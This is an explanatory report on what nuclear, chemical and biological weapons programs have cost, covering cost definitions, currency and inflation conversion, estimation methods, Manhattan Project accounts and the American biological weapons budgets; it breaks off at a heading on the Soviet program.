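# What Nuclear, Chemical and Biological Weapons Programs Have Cost

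## What a weapons budget counts and how a secret one is estimated

"Weapons of mass destruction" covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from reactions in atomic nuclei. A chemical weapon spreads a poison, such as a nerve agent, to kill or injure people. A biological weapon spreads germs, or toxins made by living things, to cause disease. Governments have worked on such weapons for more than a century, mostly in secret. In the 1990s a Japanese religious sect, Aum Shinrikyo, also tried to make chemical and biological weapons. The cost of these programs ranges from millions of dollars to many billions, and very few of the figures come from published accounts.

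Nuclear weapons are expensive because they need fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in which the explosive reaction takes place, and a country has to build large industrial plants to make it. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) estimates that about 80 percent of the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that produced the first atomic bombs, went into making fissile material. Chemical and biological weapons need nothing comparable, and programs to make them have generally cost much less.

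### Four meanings of "cost"

Program cost is everything a government spent on an effort, including plants, research, failures and approaches it abandoned. First-weapon cost is the spending up to the first usable weapon. Marginal cost is the cost of one more weapon once the plants exist. Yearly upkeep is what a government pays each year to maintain an arsenal and, usually, enlarge it.

Estimates of the cost per weapon can differ enormously for the same country. By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion in the prices of the time, according to Brookings, the Washington research institution that ran a study of American nuclear spending in the 1990s. The project had made four devices by then, which works out at about $5 billion each in 1996 prices. Brookings' *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost* gives a rough Cold War average of $4.9 million, also in 1996 prices,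 for a nuclear bomb dropped from an aircraft. The first figure is about a thousand times the second, mostly because it spreads the cost of the plants over four weapons instead of tens of thousands. A country making its first bomb would have to build the plants too, so $4.9 million is far too low an estimate of what that bomb would cost.

Neither figure is a marginal cost. Wellerstein reports that nobody in the American program really kept track of that, and that it is hard to work out from the surviving financial records. One early claim came from the chemist Irving Langmuir, who said in a December 1945 speech that the United States was making 500 atomic bombs a year at $1 million each, according to the Evening Star's *Atomic Bombs* (1945), a short item in a New Zealand newspaper. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave a Senate committee the same yearly total of $500 million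 for making more bombs, as Time magazine reported. However, seven years at Langmuir's rate would have produced about 3,500 bombs, and Stephen Schwartz's *The Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* puts the whole American arsenal at 841 weapons when Dwight Eisenhower became president. If the yearly total was right and the output was much smaller, each bomb cost far more than $1 million.

Yearly spending on a nuclear force is a different measure from the cost of a first weapon. By an American intelligence estimate, France spent about $1.1 billion on nuclear work before its first test in February 1960. It spent nearly $1 billion in 1964 alone, because the test had persuaded the government to build a whole strategic force. *Hidden Costs* (2025), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, puts the nine nuclear-armed states' spending on their arsenals at $100.2 billion in 2024.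 That figure covers one year of spending on large existing forces, so it is of very little use for estimating what a newcomer would pay for its first weapon.

A weapons budget can also include or leave out the means of delivery. Lisbeth Gronlund (2013), in *Ask a Scientist*, declined to give a simple price for one nuclear weapon, partly because government data are inconsistent or incomplete, and noted that a weapon consists of both a warhead and the system that carries it. Schwartz, who edited the book that came out of the Brookings study, puts the full American bill from 1940 to 1996 at $5.8 trillion, including the estimated cost of later cleanup and dismantlement. Developing, testing and building bombs and warheads took 7 percent of that, while aircraft, missiles, submarines and other carriers took 56 percent. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* separates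 the cost of acquiring a system from the later costs of operation and disposal, and reserves "lifetime cost" for all of them together.

### Money of different years

Then-year dollars measure spending in the prices of the year it occurred. Constant dollars convert that spending to the prices of one chosen year, so that sums from different decades can be compared. The Manhattan Project's cost of $1.89 billion is in then-year dollars. Brookings converts it to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, and Wellerstein to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars.

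Inflation between 1996 and 2012 explains only part of that difference. Wellerstein used an index of production workers' wages because most of the money went on construction, and wages rise faster than prices over long periods. Deborah Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the United States Congress, used the price index for the whole economy to convert $2.2 billion of spending up to 1946 into $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Stine therefore multiplied by 10 to reach 2008, while Brookings multiplied by more than 11 to reach 1996. Stine's multiplier is smaller, even though prices rose between 1996 and 2008, because the two studies used different indexes.

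The conversion also needs a starting year, but wartime spending was spread over several years. Brookings treated all of it as 1944 dollars because spending peaked that year and nobody appears to know what each site spent in each year.

The right index depends on the question. In *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, the economic historians Lawrence Officer and Williamson use the example of the Empire State Building, which cost $41 million in 1931. In 2011 money that is about $507 million by general prices, $2.15 billion by the pay of production workers, and $8.09 billion as the same share of national output. A price index measures what other goods people gave up. For a government project, Officer and Williamson recommend the price index that covers the whole economy over the one that covers only what consumers buy. A wage index measures the labor, and the share of output measures the burden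 on the society that paid for the project. By Stine's figures, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American output in its peak year. The same share of today's American economy, roughly $30 trillion, would be $120 billion in one year. The choice of index matters even more for older sums. *Defining Measures of Worth*, a related paper, gives answers for a comparison between 1800 and today that differ by a factor of up to 2,000.

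### Money of different countries

Exchange rates add a second conversion, which is the worse of the two for closed economies. The best account of the problem is *Costing Nuclear Programs*, an article that Alan B. Smith wrote for American intelligence officers around 1965 and that the CIA released in 1994. An exchange rate reflects what two countries trade with each other, not necessarily what a government pays at home for concrete, electricity or engineers. The Soviet Union set its own prices for all of these.

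So the analysts built their own exchange rates by comparing American and Soviet prices for well over 100 goods and activities that a nuclear program uses. In 1955 rubles, a dollar's worth of some equipment cost 2 rubles, and most equipment cost about 4. Labor and materials for construction cost about 6, uranium concentrate about 12 and electric power 15. They averaged these to about 5 rubles to the dollar for building plants and 10 for running them. They estimated Soviet spending up to mid-1960 at 100 billion rubles, including 40 billion for capital investment. At the average rates, the total comes to about $14 billion. The same total would be $25 billion at 4 rubles to the dollar and under $7 billion at 15.

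North Korea's spending is even harder to estimate. The government publishes no weapons budget, and any figure in won would be hard to convert because the official and street exchange rates have been far apart for decades.

Mixing the two conversions can produce wrong figures. In *The Price of Nonconventional Security*, the economist Asim Bashir Khan (2016) cites a 1975 request to Pakistan's prime minister for $450 million for a set of nuclear projects, and gives its value as $17.2 billion in 2015 dollars. That is a 38-fold increase, but American consumer prices rose only a little more than fourfold in those forty years, which would make the request worth about $2 billion. Khan does not explain his conversion, but the result is what one would expect if he had raised the dollar sum in line with Pakistani prices and left out the rupee's fall against the dollar. He then uses the inflated figure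 as a reason to doubt the much smaller budget that the head of Pakistan's enrichment laboratory had claimed.

Even a perfect conversion would not make two totals comparable. By Smith's figures, West Germany had spent $850 million on nuclear work by the end of 1964, not far short of what France spent before its first test, but West Germany had no weapons program. India had spent $220 million and already had every facility it needed to produce fissile material for a small weapons program.

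### How estimators reach a figure

The most direct method is an audit, which means finding the budgets or ledgers and adding them up. Smith did this for France, where official reports, parliamentary papers and the press supplied nearly everything. The total through 1964 was 19 billion francs, or $3.9 billion, and only about 1 percent of it had to be estimated. The hard part was determining the military share. The defense budget accounted for about 6.5 billion francs. Another 2.5 billion was clearly civil, and the remaining 10 billion paid for research centers, mines and plants that served both purposes. The analysts assigned 6 billion of that to the military side, for a total of about 12.5 billion. The same records could support a military total as low as 6.5 billion, if none of the shared spending is counted, or as high as 16.5 billion, if all of it is. An auditor also has to check whether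 a document records authorized or actual spending. France authorized 4.5 billion francs for 1963 and spent 3.6 billion.

Audits usually underestimate the cost of nuclear weapons because some of the spending is in budgets not labeled nuclear. The Brookings total for the Manhattan Project leaves out what the Army Air Forces spent adapting bombers and training their crews. Later American forces had many aircraft, guns and ships that could fire either nuclear or ordinary weapons, and Schwartz counted 15 percent of their cost as nuclear. That assumption adds $1.2 trillion, and he thinks it may well be too low. The Stimson Center, another Washington research group, found that doubtful items in the Department of Energy's budget change estimates only slightly, while those in the much larger Department of Defense budget can change them a great deal. Officials did not always have better figures. T.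 Keith Glennan, one of the commissioners who ran the American atomic program in 1952, told his colleagues he was "continuously at sea as to the status of our budgets", according to the NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit.

Without accounts, an estimator can work from the bottom up by listing the known buildings, staff and equipment and adding up their prices. Khan used this approach for Pakistan in 2014–15. He added $600.2 million spent by three state agencies for atomic energy, nuclear regulation and space research, $171.7 million of nuclear-related imports recorded in a trade database, and $380.8 million for staff, for a total of about $1.15 billion. A bottom-up figure tends to miss whatever the estimator does not know about, such as an undeclared site or a purchase through a front company. Khan's figure also overcounts, because it includes civil nuclear power and, if the agencies paid for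 any of the imports from their own budgets, counts those imports twice.

Other estimates for Pakistan at around the same time range from $781 million to $2.5 billion a year. Part of the spread comes from differences in scope, since one author gives $800 million for the program itself and up to $2 billion with damage to health and the environment included. Khan complains that none of these studies clearly explains its method and data, so a reader cannot tell how much of the remaining spread comes from scope and how much from error.

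An estimate by analogy uses the known cost of another country's program. China published nothing useful about its spending, so Smith's colleagues identified its installations, largely from aerial photographs, and matched each to a Western one. They valued a reactor that looked like a French one costing about $16 million at $15 to $20 million. Such estimates added up to $500 to $600 million of investment by late 1964. The analysts then assumed a Western ratio between investment and total spending, which gave a total of about $1 billion.

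Estimates based on another country's costs usually err by assuming that a beginner is as efficient as that country. France's uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte cost 25 to 50 percent more than early American plants of similar size, even after analysts adjusted the American costs for inflation. The gap would have been wider if they had compared it with a modern American plant. Cheap labor can have the opposite effect, because American prices overstate what a poor country pays its builders. But using scarce engineers and materials burdens a poor economy, and Smith warns that the dollar total for China does not capture that burden.

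Cost estimates made by analogy can be far off, as a Korean Nuclear Society conference paper shows. Suh and Yim (2015), in *Examination of Economic Feasibility of Nuclear Weapons in the Republic of Korea*, scaled American costs to a South Korean arsenal of ten warheads. They began with $2 billion for two warheads in 1945 and $640 billion, in 2014 dollars, for about 7,700 warheads over the whole history of the American program. From these they derived a learning rate of 72 percent, which in the usual meaning of the term means that each doubling of the number built cuts the unit cost to 72 percent of its previous level. They argued that American data suit South Korea because the two countries rank close together on an international index of innovation. Their result was about $2.2 million a warhead, including nuclear materials and running costs, plus $134 million for research and $201 million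 for plants. Ten warheads would then cost some $360 million, about a third of what France or China spent to get its first weapon, even before adjusting those 1950s and 1960s figures for inflation.

There are three problems with this estimate.

1. The inputs do not lead to the answer in any obvious way. $640 billion divided by 7,700 warheads is $83 million each, almost forty times the paper's figure, and Suh and Yim do not show the steps between.
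2. The number of warheads is wrong for the purpose. The United States built more than 70,000, by Schwartz's count, so 7,700 looks like the size of a stockpile at one moment. With the larger number the average falls to about $9 million.
3. The learning belongs to the country that did the building. Going from two warheads to ten is a little over two doublings, and on a 72 percent curve that only halves the unit cost. To reach a figure in the low millions, South Korea would have to start with experience that it does not have, and the paper itself says the country lacks enrichment and reprocessing plants.

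Suh and Yim call their work "a rather simplistic academic exercise", and the low price does not affect their conclusion that South Korea should not build the weapons. They assumed that sanctions would cut the country's trade by 10 to 90 percent, and losses on that scale would far exceed any plausible cost of warheads. The $2.2 million figure could mislead if it is quoted outside the paper as the price of a bomb.

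A share estimate assumes that some percentage of national income or the military budget went to the weapons, so it requires no knowledge of the program itself. Several outsiders have estimated North Korea's spending this way. The method doesn't consistently run high or low, because the result depends on the percentage chosen. Small differences in that percentage change the result by large sums. Khan writes that Pakistan spends about 1 percent of its output on the nuclear program, twice what another author had suggested. Pakistan's economy was then worth roughly $270 billion, so 1 percent would be $2.7 billion, but Khan's own figure of $1.1 billion is only about 0.4 percent.

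When a defector or an official has revealed a program's headcount, multiplying it by a cost per head gives a quick estimate. Khan's $380.8 million for 120,000 people comes to about $3,200 each per year. An earlier estimate that he cites, by Hari Sud, gives $2 billion for 12,000 scientists and engineers over nine years, or about $18,500 each per year. Khan's headcount covers every employee and Sud's only the highly trained, but either could end up in a calculation as "staff of the Pakistani program". A payroll estimate understates a program's total cost because it leaves out buildings, equipment and materials. It can also overstate the payroll itself if the headcount includes guards, drivers or people who worked on power stations.

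Finally, some contracts, invoices and sellers' offers give a price. These prices are good evidence of an item's cost but poor evidence of the whole program's, since most of a program is not bought on any market. Reported prices also vary by source. One account puts Pakistan's purchase of missiles from North Korea in the 1990s at less than $50 million, and another at $200 million. Asking prices tend to overstate spending, since a buyer may have bargained or walked away. Contract records are easier to find for states that buy openly from companies. ICAN (2026) counts at least $38 billion that contractors earned from nuclear weapons work in 2025.

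The reliability of a cost total depends mostly on the records behind it, which differ greatly between programs.

| Program | Kind of record | Likely reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and the American biological weapons program | Official accounts | High for the totals, lower for costs in other agencies' budgets |
| Soviet nuclear program | Figures disclosed later, American intelligence estimates | Rough size only, because of the ruble |
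| South African nuclear program | Government figures disclosed after the program ended | Fair, though the government decided what to include |
| Israeli and Pakistani nuclear programs | Memoirs, diplomatic records, outside estimates | Fair for single payments, low for totals |
| A.Q. Khan network, which sold nuclear technology out of Pakistan | Prices asked and paid | Fair for single deals, low for what a buyer's whole program cost |
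| Iraqi programs before 1991 | Inspectors' findings | Fair for plants and equipment, lower for total spending |
| North Korean nuclear and missile programs | Outside estimates, by share or analogy | Low |
| Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization | Defectors' testimony | Fair for staff and sites, low for money |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Police and court records | Fair to good for assets and purchases, lower for the share that went on weapons |

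## Official accounts of the Manhattan Project and the American biological weapons program

The financial accounts of the Manhattan Project are unusually complete. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson published them in the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project in 1947. Brookings and Wellerstein both take their figures from that book. The totals cover 1942 through 1945 and are not adjusted for inflation.

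Hewlett and Anderson split each line of costs into "plant" and "operations" but did not define either word. Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and one-off purchases, and that operations means daily running costs such as wages and electricity.

| Site or activity | Total ($ million) | Plant | Operations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all lines | 1,188 | 883 | 306 | 63% |
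| – K-25, uranium enrichment | 512 | 458 | 54 | 27% |
| – Y-12, uranium enrichment | 478 | 301 | 177 | 25% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | 156 | 101 | 55 | 8% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | 27 | 12 | 15 | 1% |
| – S-50, uranium enrichment | 16 | 11 | 5 | 1% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 340 | 50 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 21 | 83 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, weapons laboratory | 74 | 37 | 37 | 4% |
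| Research and development | 70 | 63 | 6 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 23 | 15 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 16 | 11 | 1% |
| **Total** | **1,890** | **1,382** | **508** | **100%** |

(Rounding makes some columns differ slightly from their totals.)

### Factories and a laboratory

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and Hanford, in Washington State, together accounted for 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent.

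The 84 percent slightly overstates the share spent on making fissile material, because it includes $156 million for the Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities and $27 million for a research laboratory there. The three enrichment plants and Hanford alone cost $1,396 million, or 74 percent. But the plants could not have run without the utilities, so the true share is between those two figures.

Plant accounted for 73 percent of all spending and operations for 27 percent, but the split varied a lot by site. Spending at K-25 and Hanford was almost entirely on construction, with plant making up 89 and 87 percent. Y-12 needed far more labor and supplies to run, and its $177 million of operating costs were over a third of the project's total operating costs. Spending at Los Alamos was split evenly. Oddly, 91 percent of research and development spending is counted as plant, although research money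 normally goes to salaries. Hewlett and Anderson's source may have treated research contracts as one-off purchases, which would fit Wellerstein's guess, but the odd classification is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 73 percent figure.

Wellerstein argues that most histories of the bomb give too much attention to Los Alamos and too little to the factories, which they treat as a step that followed once the theory was done. He attributes this partly to secrecy. The physics was the easiest part to declassify, and much of it was already known abroad, so the government's official 1945 account was mostly about physics and left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the construction of the plants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress that year that scientists had been necessary to the bomb but could not have made it by themselves. German scientists understood a good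 deal of the physics, but Wellerstein thinks Germany was never close to a bomb because it never began building the industry needed to make one.

### Several routes at once

The biggest reason the Manhattan Project cost so much is that it pursued several ways of making fissile material at the same time. It built three plants to enrich uranium, each using a different process, and a separate site to make plutonium. In 1942 nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale, or which would work soonest. Trying them one after another would have been cheaper but could have added years.

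The table gives a rough idea of what this cost. If the project had made only plutonium, and had still paid in full for Clinton Laboratories, raw materials, Los Alamos, research and overhead, it would have cost about $700 million, or 37 percent of the actual total. If it had dropped plutonium and the heavy water plants but kept all three enrichment plants, it would have saved only about a quarter. These estimates rely on hindsight. Also, by 1945 the project was running the three enrichment plants together to get enough material for one bomb, so they weren't pure duplicates.

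The heavy water plants are a clearer case of insurance. They produced a substitute in case the material chosen for Hanford's reactors proved unsuitable. That material proved suitable, and the project made no large-scale use of heavy water during the war. The government spent $27 million on the plants, a third of what it spent on Los Alamos.

Haste raised costs in smaller ways too. After the test of July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested to General Groves that they take time to use their uranium more economically, which would have yielded more bombs and lowered the cost of each. Groves refused because he wanted the first uranium bomb ready as soon as possible, according to Wellerstein.

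Much of the equipment was also new. The project's patent officers recorded 5,600 separate inventions by the end of 1946 and approved about 2,100 patent applications. Cameron Reed, a physicist who found the actual records, puts Oak Ridge's share of all the electricity generated in the United States at about 0.9 percent, far below the one-seventh often cited.

### People

According to the Manhattan Project's own personnel report, employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after the Army began construction. Most early workers were in construction. Their numbers peaked in the first half of 1944, and plant operators then became the larger group. Los Alamos never employed more than a couple of thousand people. Spending peaked in August 1944, two months after employment.

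Peak employment understates how many people worked on the bomb, because turnover was high. The project hired about 610,000 people through the end of 1946, and some 560,000 of them had left by then. An average of 20 percent of construction workers at Hanford left every month, compared with 17 percent of construction workers and 6.6 percent of plant operating staff at Oak Ridge. If turnover across the project averaged 17 percent a month, which roughly reproduces the total number of hires, about 485,000 people had joined by August 1945, or close to 1 percent of the American labor force at the time. This estimate counts hires, so anyone who left and came back is counted twice.

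Of the workers who resigned from construction at Hanford, only 2 percent complained about wages, while 26 percent cited illness and 20 percent blamed either working conditions or the poor living conditions in the desert camp. The remote site made secrecy and safety somewhat easier for the Army, but it also meant replacing a fifth of the builders each month. The accounts don't show what this turnover cost in recruitment, transport and lost work.

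### Measured against the war

Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, compares the project's cost with a Pentagon figure of $288 billion for the whole American war effort. The project accounted for less than 1 percent of that total, or $7 of every $1,000 by Wellerstein's calculation.

Brookings puts the cost of the Manhattan Project through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars. In the same dollars, it puts the Army's wartime spending at $64 billion on tanks, $31.5 billion on bombs, mines and grenades, and $24 billion on small arms, excluding their ammunition. The atomic bomb cost less than any of these, but all the money went to one project that produced nothing usable until the last month of the war. The United States could afford for the project to fail, unlike most of the countries that tried later.

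### What the total leaves out

The $1.89 billion excludes the Army Air Forces' bomber work, which cost $76 million in 1996 dollars. This work, called Project SILVERPLATE, covered modifying 46 B-29 bombers, training crews and supporting their base on the Pacific island of Tinian. The $76 million was less than half a percent of what the bombs had cost by then.

The $76 million probably leaves out the price of the aircraft. Wellerstein cites a price of about $640,000 for a B-29. At that price, the 46 bombers cost about $29 million when new, or about $340 million in 1996 dollars. Adding the $76 million and the $340 million still raises the project's cost by only 2 percent.

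The 3,970 B-29s that the United States built cost about $2.5 billion without research and development, which is more than the Manhattan Project cost. It seems right to leave them out of the bomb's cost because the Air Forces wanted them anyway. A country without a suitable aircraft or missile would have to include the cost of acquiring one.

The total also stops at December 1945. Spending through 1946 was about $2.2 billion, the figure Stine used for Congress, so 1946 added about $300 million. Some support from other parts of the government was never recorded as spending, including silver that the Treasury lent and part of the value of land that the Army seized. Cleanup of the sites came decades later and was paid for from other budgets.

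### Testing the $5 billion bomb

The first four devices cost an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but most of that paid for factories that kept operating after the war. Nobody recorded the marginal cost of another bomb, but the split between spending on plant and on operations allows a rough estimate of how much less it would have cost.

If all the project's operating costs to the end of 1945, but none of its plant costs, are divided among the four devices, each cost $127 million at the time, or about $1.4 billion in 1996 dollars. This is less than a third of the average cost per device, but still too high for a marginal cost. It includes the cost of starting up plants that nobody had run before, and by December 1945 the plants had also made material for later bombs.

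Hanford's operating costs give a lower figure. They came to $50 million by the end of 1945, and three of the four devices used plutonium, so the cost was about $17 million per plutonium device, or $190 million in 1996 dollars. This estimate is too low in that it omits raw materials and all work at Los Alamos, but like the first figure it also includes some of the cost of later bombs.

A reasonable guess is that one more bomb in late 1945 would have cost between a few percent and a quarter of the average cost per device. The plants alone added $346 million, in the prices of the time, to the cost of each of the four devices. Had the same plants produced a hundred bombs, they would have added less than $14 million to each. A buyer who wants only a handful of weapons saves very little this way. Even for a first program, though, the $5 billion average is probably too high if the buyer follows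 only one route and already knows that it works.

### The biological program in wartime

The American biological weapons program ran from 1942 to 1969, and its financial record is much thinner than the Manhattan Project's. The main source is *US Army Activity in the U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, an internal history that the Army finished in February 1977 and released with deletions in 2009. It began as a briefing for Congress and officials and covers policy and organization more than money. According to the history, some of the working papers no longer existed.

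The American biological weapons program started outside the Army. In 1942 President Roosevelt approved a small civilian body, the War Research Service, under George W. Merck, who ran the drug company Merck. Merck wrote in *A Report to The Secretary of War* that the service considered building its own laboratories but chose to use existing ones, mostly at universities, for reasons of efficiency, economy and security. Its money came from the President's emergency fund, and one specially appointed official handled the accounts.

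This arrangement kept the visible budget small. Universities often lent their scientists to the government, and in other cases the fund paid the staff and bought the equipment. Neither the lent scientists nor the use of existing buildings would appear as spending on biological weapons. Prominent civilian microbiologists organized the wartime research and staffed its main laboratory, according to a University of Minnesota dissertation by Vogel.

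Larger-scale work required new buildings, so in April 1943 the Army's Chemical Warfare Service began construction at Camp Detrick, a small airfield in Maryland. The Army took over the whole program in June 1944. By the U.S. Army's count, the program had 3,900 people at four sites at its peak: 2,800 from the Army, nearly 1,000 from the Navy and about 100 civilians. Because 97 percent of the staff were in uniform, most of the payroll would have been part of the two services' ordinary costs.

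One of the four sites was a production plant in Indiana. It made only a harmless test organism before the war ended, and the government sold the plant to the drug company Pfizer.

The Army's historians give no total cost for the war years. The only total in circulation, $400 million for 1943 to 1945, comes from a copy of an encyclopedia article, *United States biological weapons program*. That figure is hard to believe if it is in wartime dollars. It would be over five times the cost of Los Alamos and more than $100,000 per member of the peak staff, compared with $15,000 for the Manhattan Project, which was building some of the largest factories in the world. The figure may be in later prices, or it may include other work of the Chemical Warfare Service. Because the $400 million has no known source, the number of staff is a better guide to the size of the wartime program.

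### Building a production plant

After the war the program went back to research, most of it at Camp Detrick. From 1946 to 1950 it produced no weapons and had nowhere to make them. Late in 1950 the Korean War prompted the Secretary of Defense to approve recommendations for expanding the work, and in February 1951 the Army broke ground for a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

The Army expected the plant to cost $69 million and to start production in October 1952. It cost about $90 million, 30 percent more, and production began in December 1953. The plant was ready in the spring of 1954, about three years after the groundbreaking and just ahead of the July deadline the Joint Chiefs of Staff had set.

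The Arkansas plant is the largest single expense listed in the Army's history of its biological weapons program. Camp Detrick gained over $10 million worth of laboratories and pilot plants in 1953, and another $15.6 million worth between 1954 and 1958. In 1962 the Army approved $20.1 million to modify and expand the Arkansas plant. Together with the cost of the original plant, these sums come to about $136 million over twelve years. In 1945 prices the original plant cost around $60 million, less than Los Alamos and about an eighth as much as K-25.

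The Army briefly tried to run its biological weapons program the way the nuclear program was run. In response to a committee's criticism of the biological program's management, a panel under Major General K. D. Nichols, Groves's former deputy in the Manhattan Project, proposed that a private contractor operate it under a small government staff, as companies did for the Atomic Energy Commission. The Army chose a bidder, but the firm withdrew during final negotiations in December 1953, and government employees continued to run the program.

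### Yearly budgets and the figures that disagree

The Army's historians give annual budgets for only a few years. Funding for the Army's biological programs fell from $38 million in fiscal year 1966 to $31 million in fiscal year 1969. The historians attribute the decline to the cost of the Vietnam War and to progress toward a disarmament agreement at the United Nations.

Those sums seem to cover both offensive and defensive work, but they don't cover everything that other services spent. The Air Force, for example, bought bomb casings for the Army to fill. The Army also did research for the other services and the CIA, and the history doesn't make clear who paid for it.

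Another version of the encyclopedia article *United States biological weapons program* puts the budget at $300 million a year when President Nixon ended the program, almost ten times the Army's figure. Spending by the other services could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it, since the Army did the research for all the services and owned the production plant.

A Senate committee vote in 1969 also points to the lower figure. *Evolution of Biological Warfare Policy, 1945-1990* records that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove the entire $16 million authorization for offensive research and development on chemical and biological weapons. If that covered all offensive research on both, a biological budget of $300 million would have had to go almost entirely to production, testing and defense. The $300 million most likely covers both chemical and biological warfare, including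 gas, protective equipment and perhaps the herbicides that American forces were spraying in Vietnam. For biological weapons alone, a figure between $30 million and $40 million is much easier to defend.

If the Army typically spent $31 to $38 million a year from 1951 to 1969, it spent about $600 to $720 million in total. After adjusting for inflation, that is around a fifth of what the Manhattan Project cost in four years. The estimate is rough because the budgets of the 1950s may have been quite different, and it leaves out the war years.

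Official plans were more ambitious than the budgets. In 1959 the Defense Department's research director, Herbert York, recommended a fivefold increase in research, development and testing for chemical and biological weapons over five years. In 1961 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs what a full range of such weapons would cost, and they estimated about $4 billion, including $135 to $169 million a year for research and testing. McNamara's deputy approved most of the review's biological proposals but left out a strategic weapon for delivery by air. Both the total and the annual figure were estimates for chemical and biological weapons together, so neither shows what the biological program cost.

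### Compared with the nuclear program

During the war, the biological program had about one employee for every 32 in the Manhattan Project. It was still larger than Los Alamos, so almost all of the difference was in the people who built and ran the factories. A nuclear program needed tens of thousands of people for its plants before it could have a weapon, while the biological program could do years of research with a staff the size of a large hospital's.

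The gap between nuclear and biological spending was just as wide in the 1960s. The 1966 biological budget of $38 million is roughly $160 to $180 million in 1996 dollars. Schwartz estimates that the United States spent about $400 billion in 1996 dollars on developing, testing and building nuclear bombs and warheads between 1940 and 1996. That averages $7 billion a year, about forty times the biological budget. The $400 billion excludes the missiles, submarines and bombers that made up most of the nuclear spending.

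In January 1946 the War Department published part of Merck's findings. *Offensive-Defensive Study Of Disease Germs For Use In War* (1946), a report in New Zealand's Northern Advocate, highlighted his warning that many countries, large and small, could develop biological weapons without huge production facilities, perhaps under cover of ordinary medical research. The budgets support his point about the size of the facilities. But the American experience suggests that the hard part was producing a weapon an army could rely on, and the budgets don't show that a cheap program would do that.

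### What the money bought

The American biological weapons program ended with a small stock of weapons and considerable doubt about their value. The Army first gained a limited capability, against crops, in 1951. Work on weapons against livestock stopped in 1954 because officials concluded that it had no military worth. The Air Force lost interest in the anticrop weapon, the government scrapped it in 1959, and the Army restarted production in 1962. Stopping and restarting wastes money, though the Army's historians don't estimate how much.

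In 1961 a Defense Department working group reviewed the biological weapons available for use against people. It found only one type of Air Force bomb, which the Arkansas plant could fill with one disease agent. By then, ten years had passed since the Korean War expansion, and some $115 million had been spent on construction. Harold Brown, who had succeeded York as research director, told McNamara that the weapons had great potential but were operational only in the most limited sense, and that nobody had the data to judge their effect properly. The program later grew more capable, and the plant produced six agents between 1964 and 1967. But the filled weapons stayed in storage in Arkansas and left only for tests.

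Officials disagreed about what had held the program back. In 1953 a committee of the Joint Chiefs blamed mainly gaps in the biological sciences. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs blamed limited budgets for slow progress on offensive weapons. Each explanation could have been right when it was given, since the 1953 review came at the end of a rapid expansion and the 1958 one after several leaner years. But the 1961 working group complained chiefly about a lack of realistic field testing, which more money could not easily have sped up. The government needed remote sites, assurances about safety and, after 1963, the President's personal approval for any experiment that might have lasting effects on the environment. The Army set up a separate test organization in 1962 with 227 authorized staff, but the Defense Department approved only part of its first set of proposals.

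One test, in July 1945, showed that the atomic bomb worked. Biological weapons were harder to evaluate because their effects depend on weather, on living organisms that die or change, and on how people respond to infection. No single test could settle their worth, so successive reviewers kept asking for more data.

### Why it ended

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the American program to defense. He extended the ban to toxins in February 1970.

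The U.S. Army's historians say the main objection to biological weapons was that no one could be sure of controlling them once they were released. Nixon's advisers also thought the weapons unreliable, and judged that the United States did not need them as a deterrent because its other forces could answer any threat from other countries' biological weapons. Nixon did not end the program to save money. It was cheap by Defense Department standards, and the savings were trivial compared with the cost of the Vietnam War.

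There was also political pressure in the same direction. American use of herbicides and riot-control agents in Vietnam had drawn criticism since the mid-1960s, and many people confused these with biological warfare, partly because the Army's biological laboratory had done the technical work on herbicides. President Johnson's science adviser had recommended a policy of no first use in 1966, but Johnson took no action. By the summer of 1969, Britain had proposed a draft treaty against biological weapons, and Congress was adding its own restrictions. In August, amendments to the defense procurement bill banned open-air tests of lethal agents and required the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress twice a year on spending on the chemical and biological programs.

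The low cost of biological weapons was an argument for giving them up. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biochemist who did most to persuade the administration, told Congress in 1989 that the American program had been pioneering a technology that others could easily copy. The United States had already paid for a nuclear arsenal that few countries could match, so it stood to lose if a much cheaper weapon of mass destruction spread, and its own research was making that more likely.

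The argument assumes that other governments would have gained more from the knowledge than the United States did. The Army had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and still had doubts about the result. A government that cared less about control, or wanted only to frighten its neighbors, might have been satisfied with less.

Winding the program down took over three years. The Army destroyed its stocks of antipersonnel weapons between May 1971 and May 1972, and the last of the anticrop material by February 1973. The Arkansas plant became a federal center for research on toxic substances, and the National Cancer Institute took over the production buildings at Fort Detrick, formerly Camp Detrick. Biological defense cost the Army $11.8 million in fiscal year 1973. Another chapter of the same history gives $10.2 million for that year, apparently because it counts only research and development.

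## Figures disclosed later for the Soviet and South African nuclear programs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and kept the cost secret until the state dissolved. South Africa kept its whole program secret until 1993, when its president announced that the country had built and dismantled six bombs and disclosed how much it had spent. Russian archives that opened in the 1990s have filled in part of the Soviet record, but only enough for a rough estimate of the cost.

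### The Soviet project in rubles

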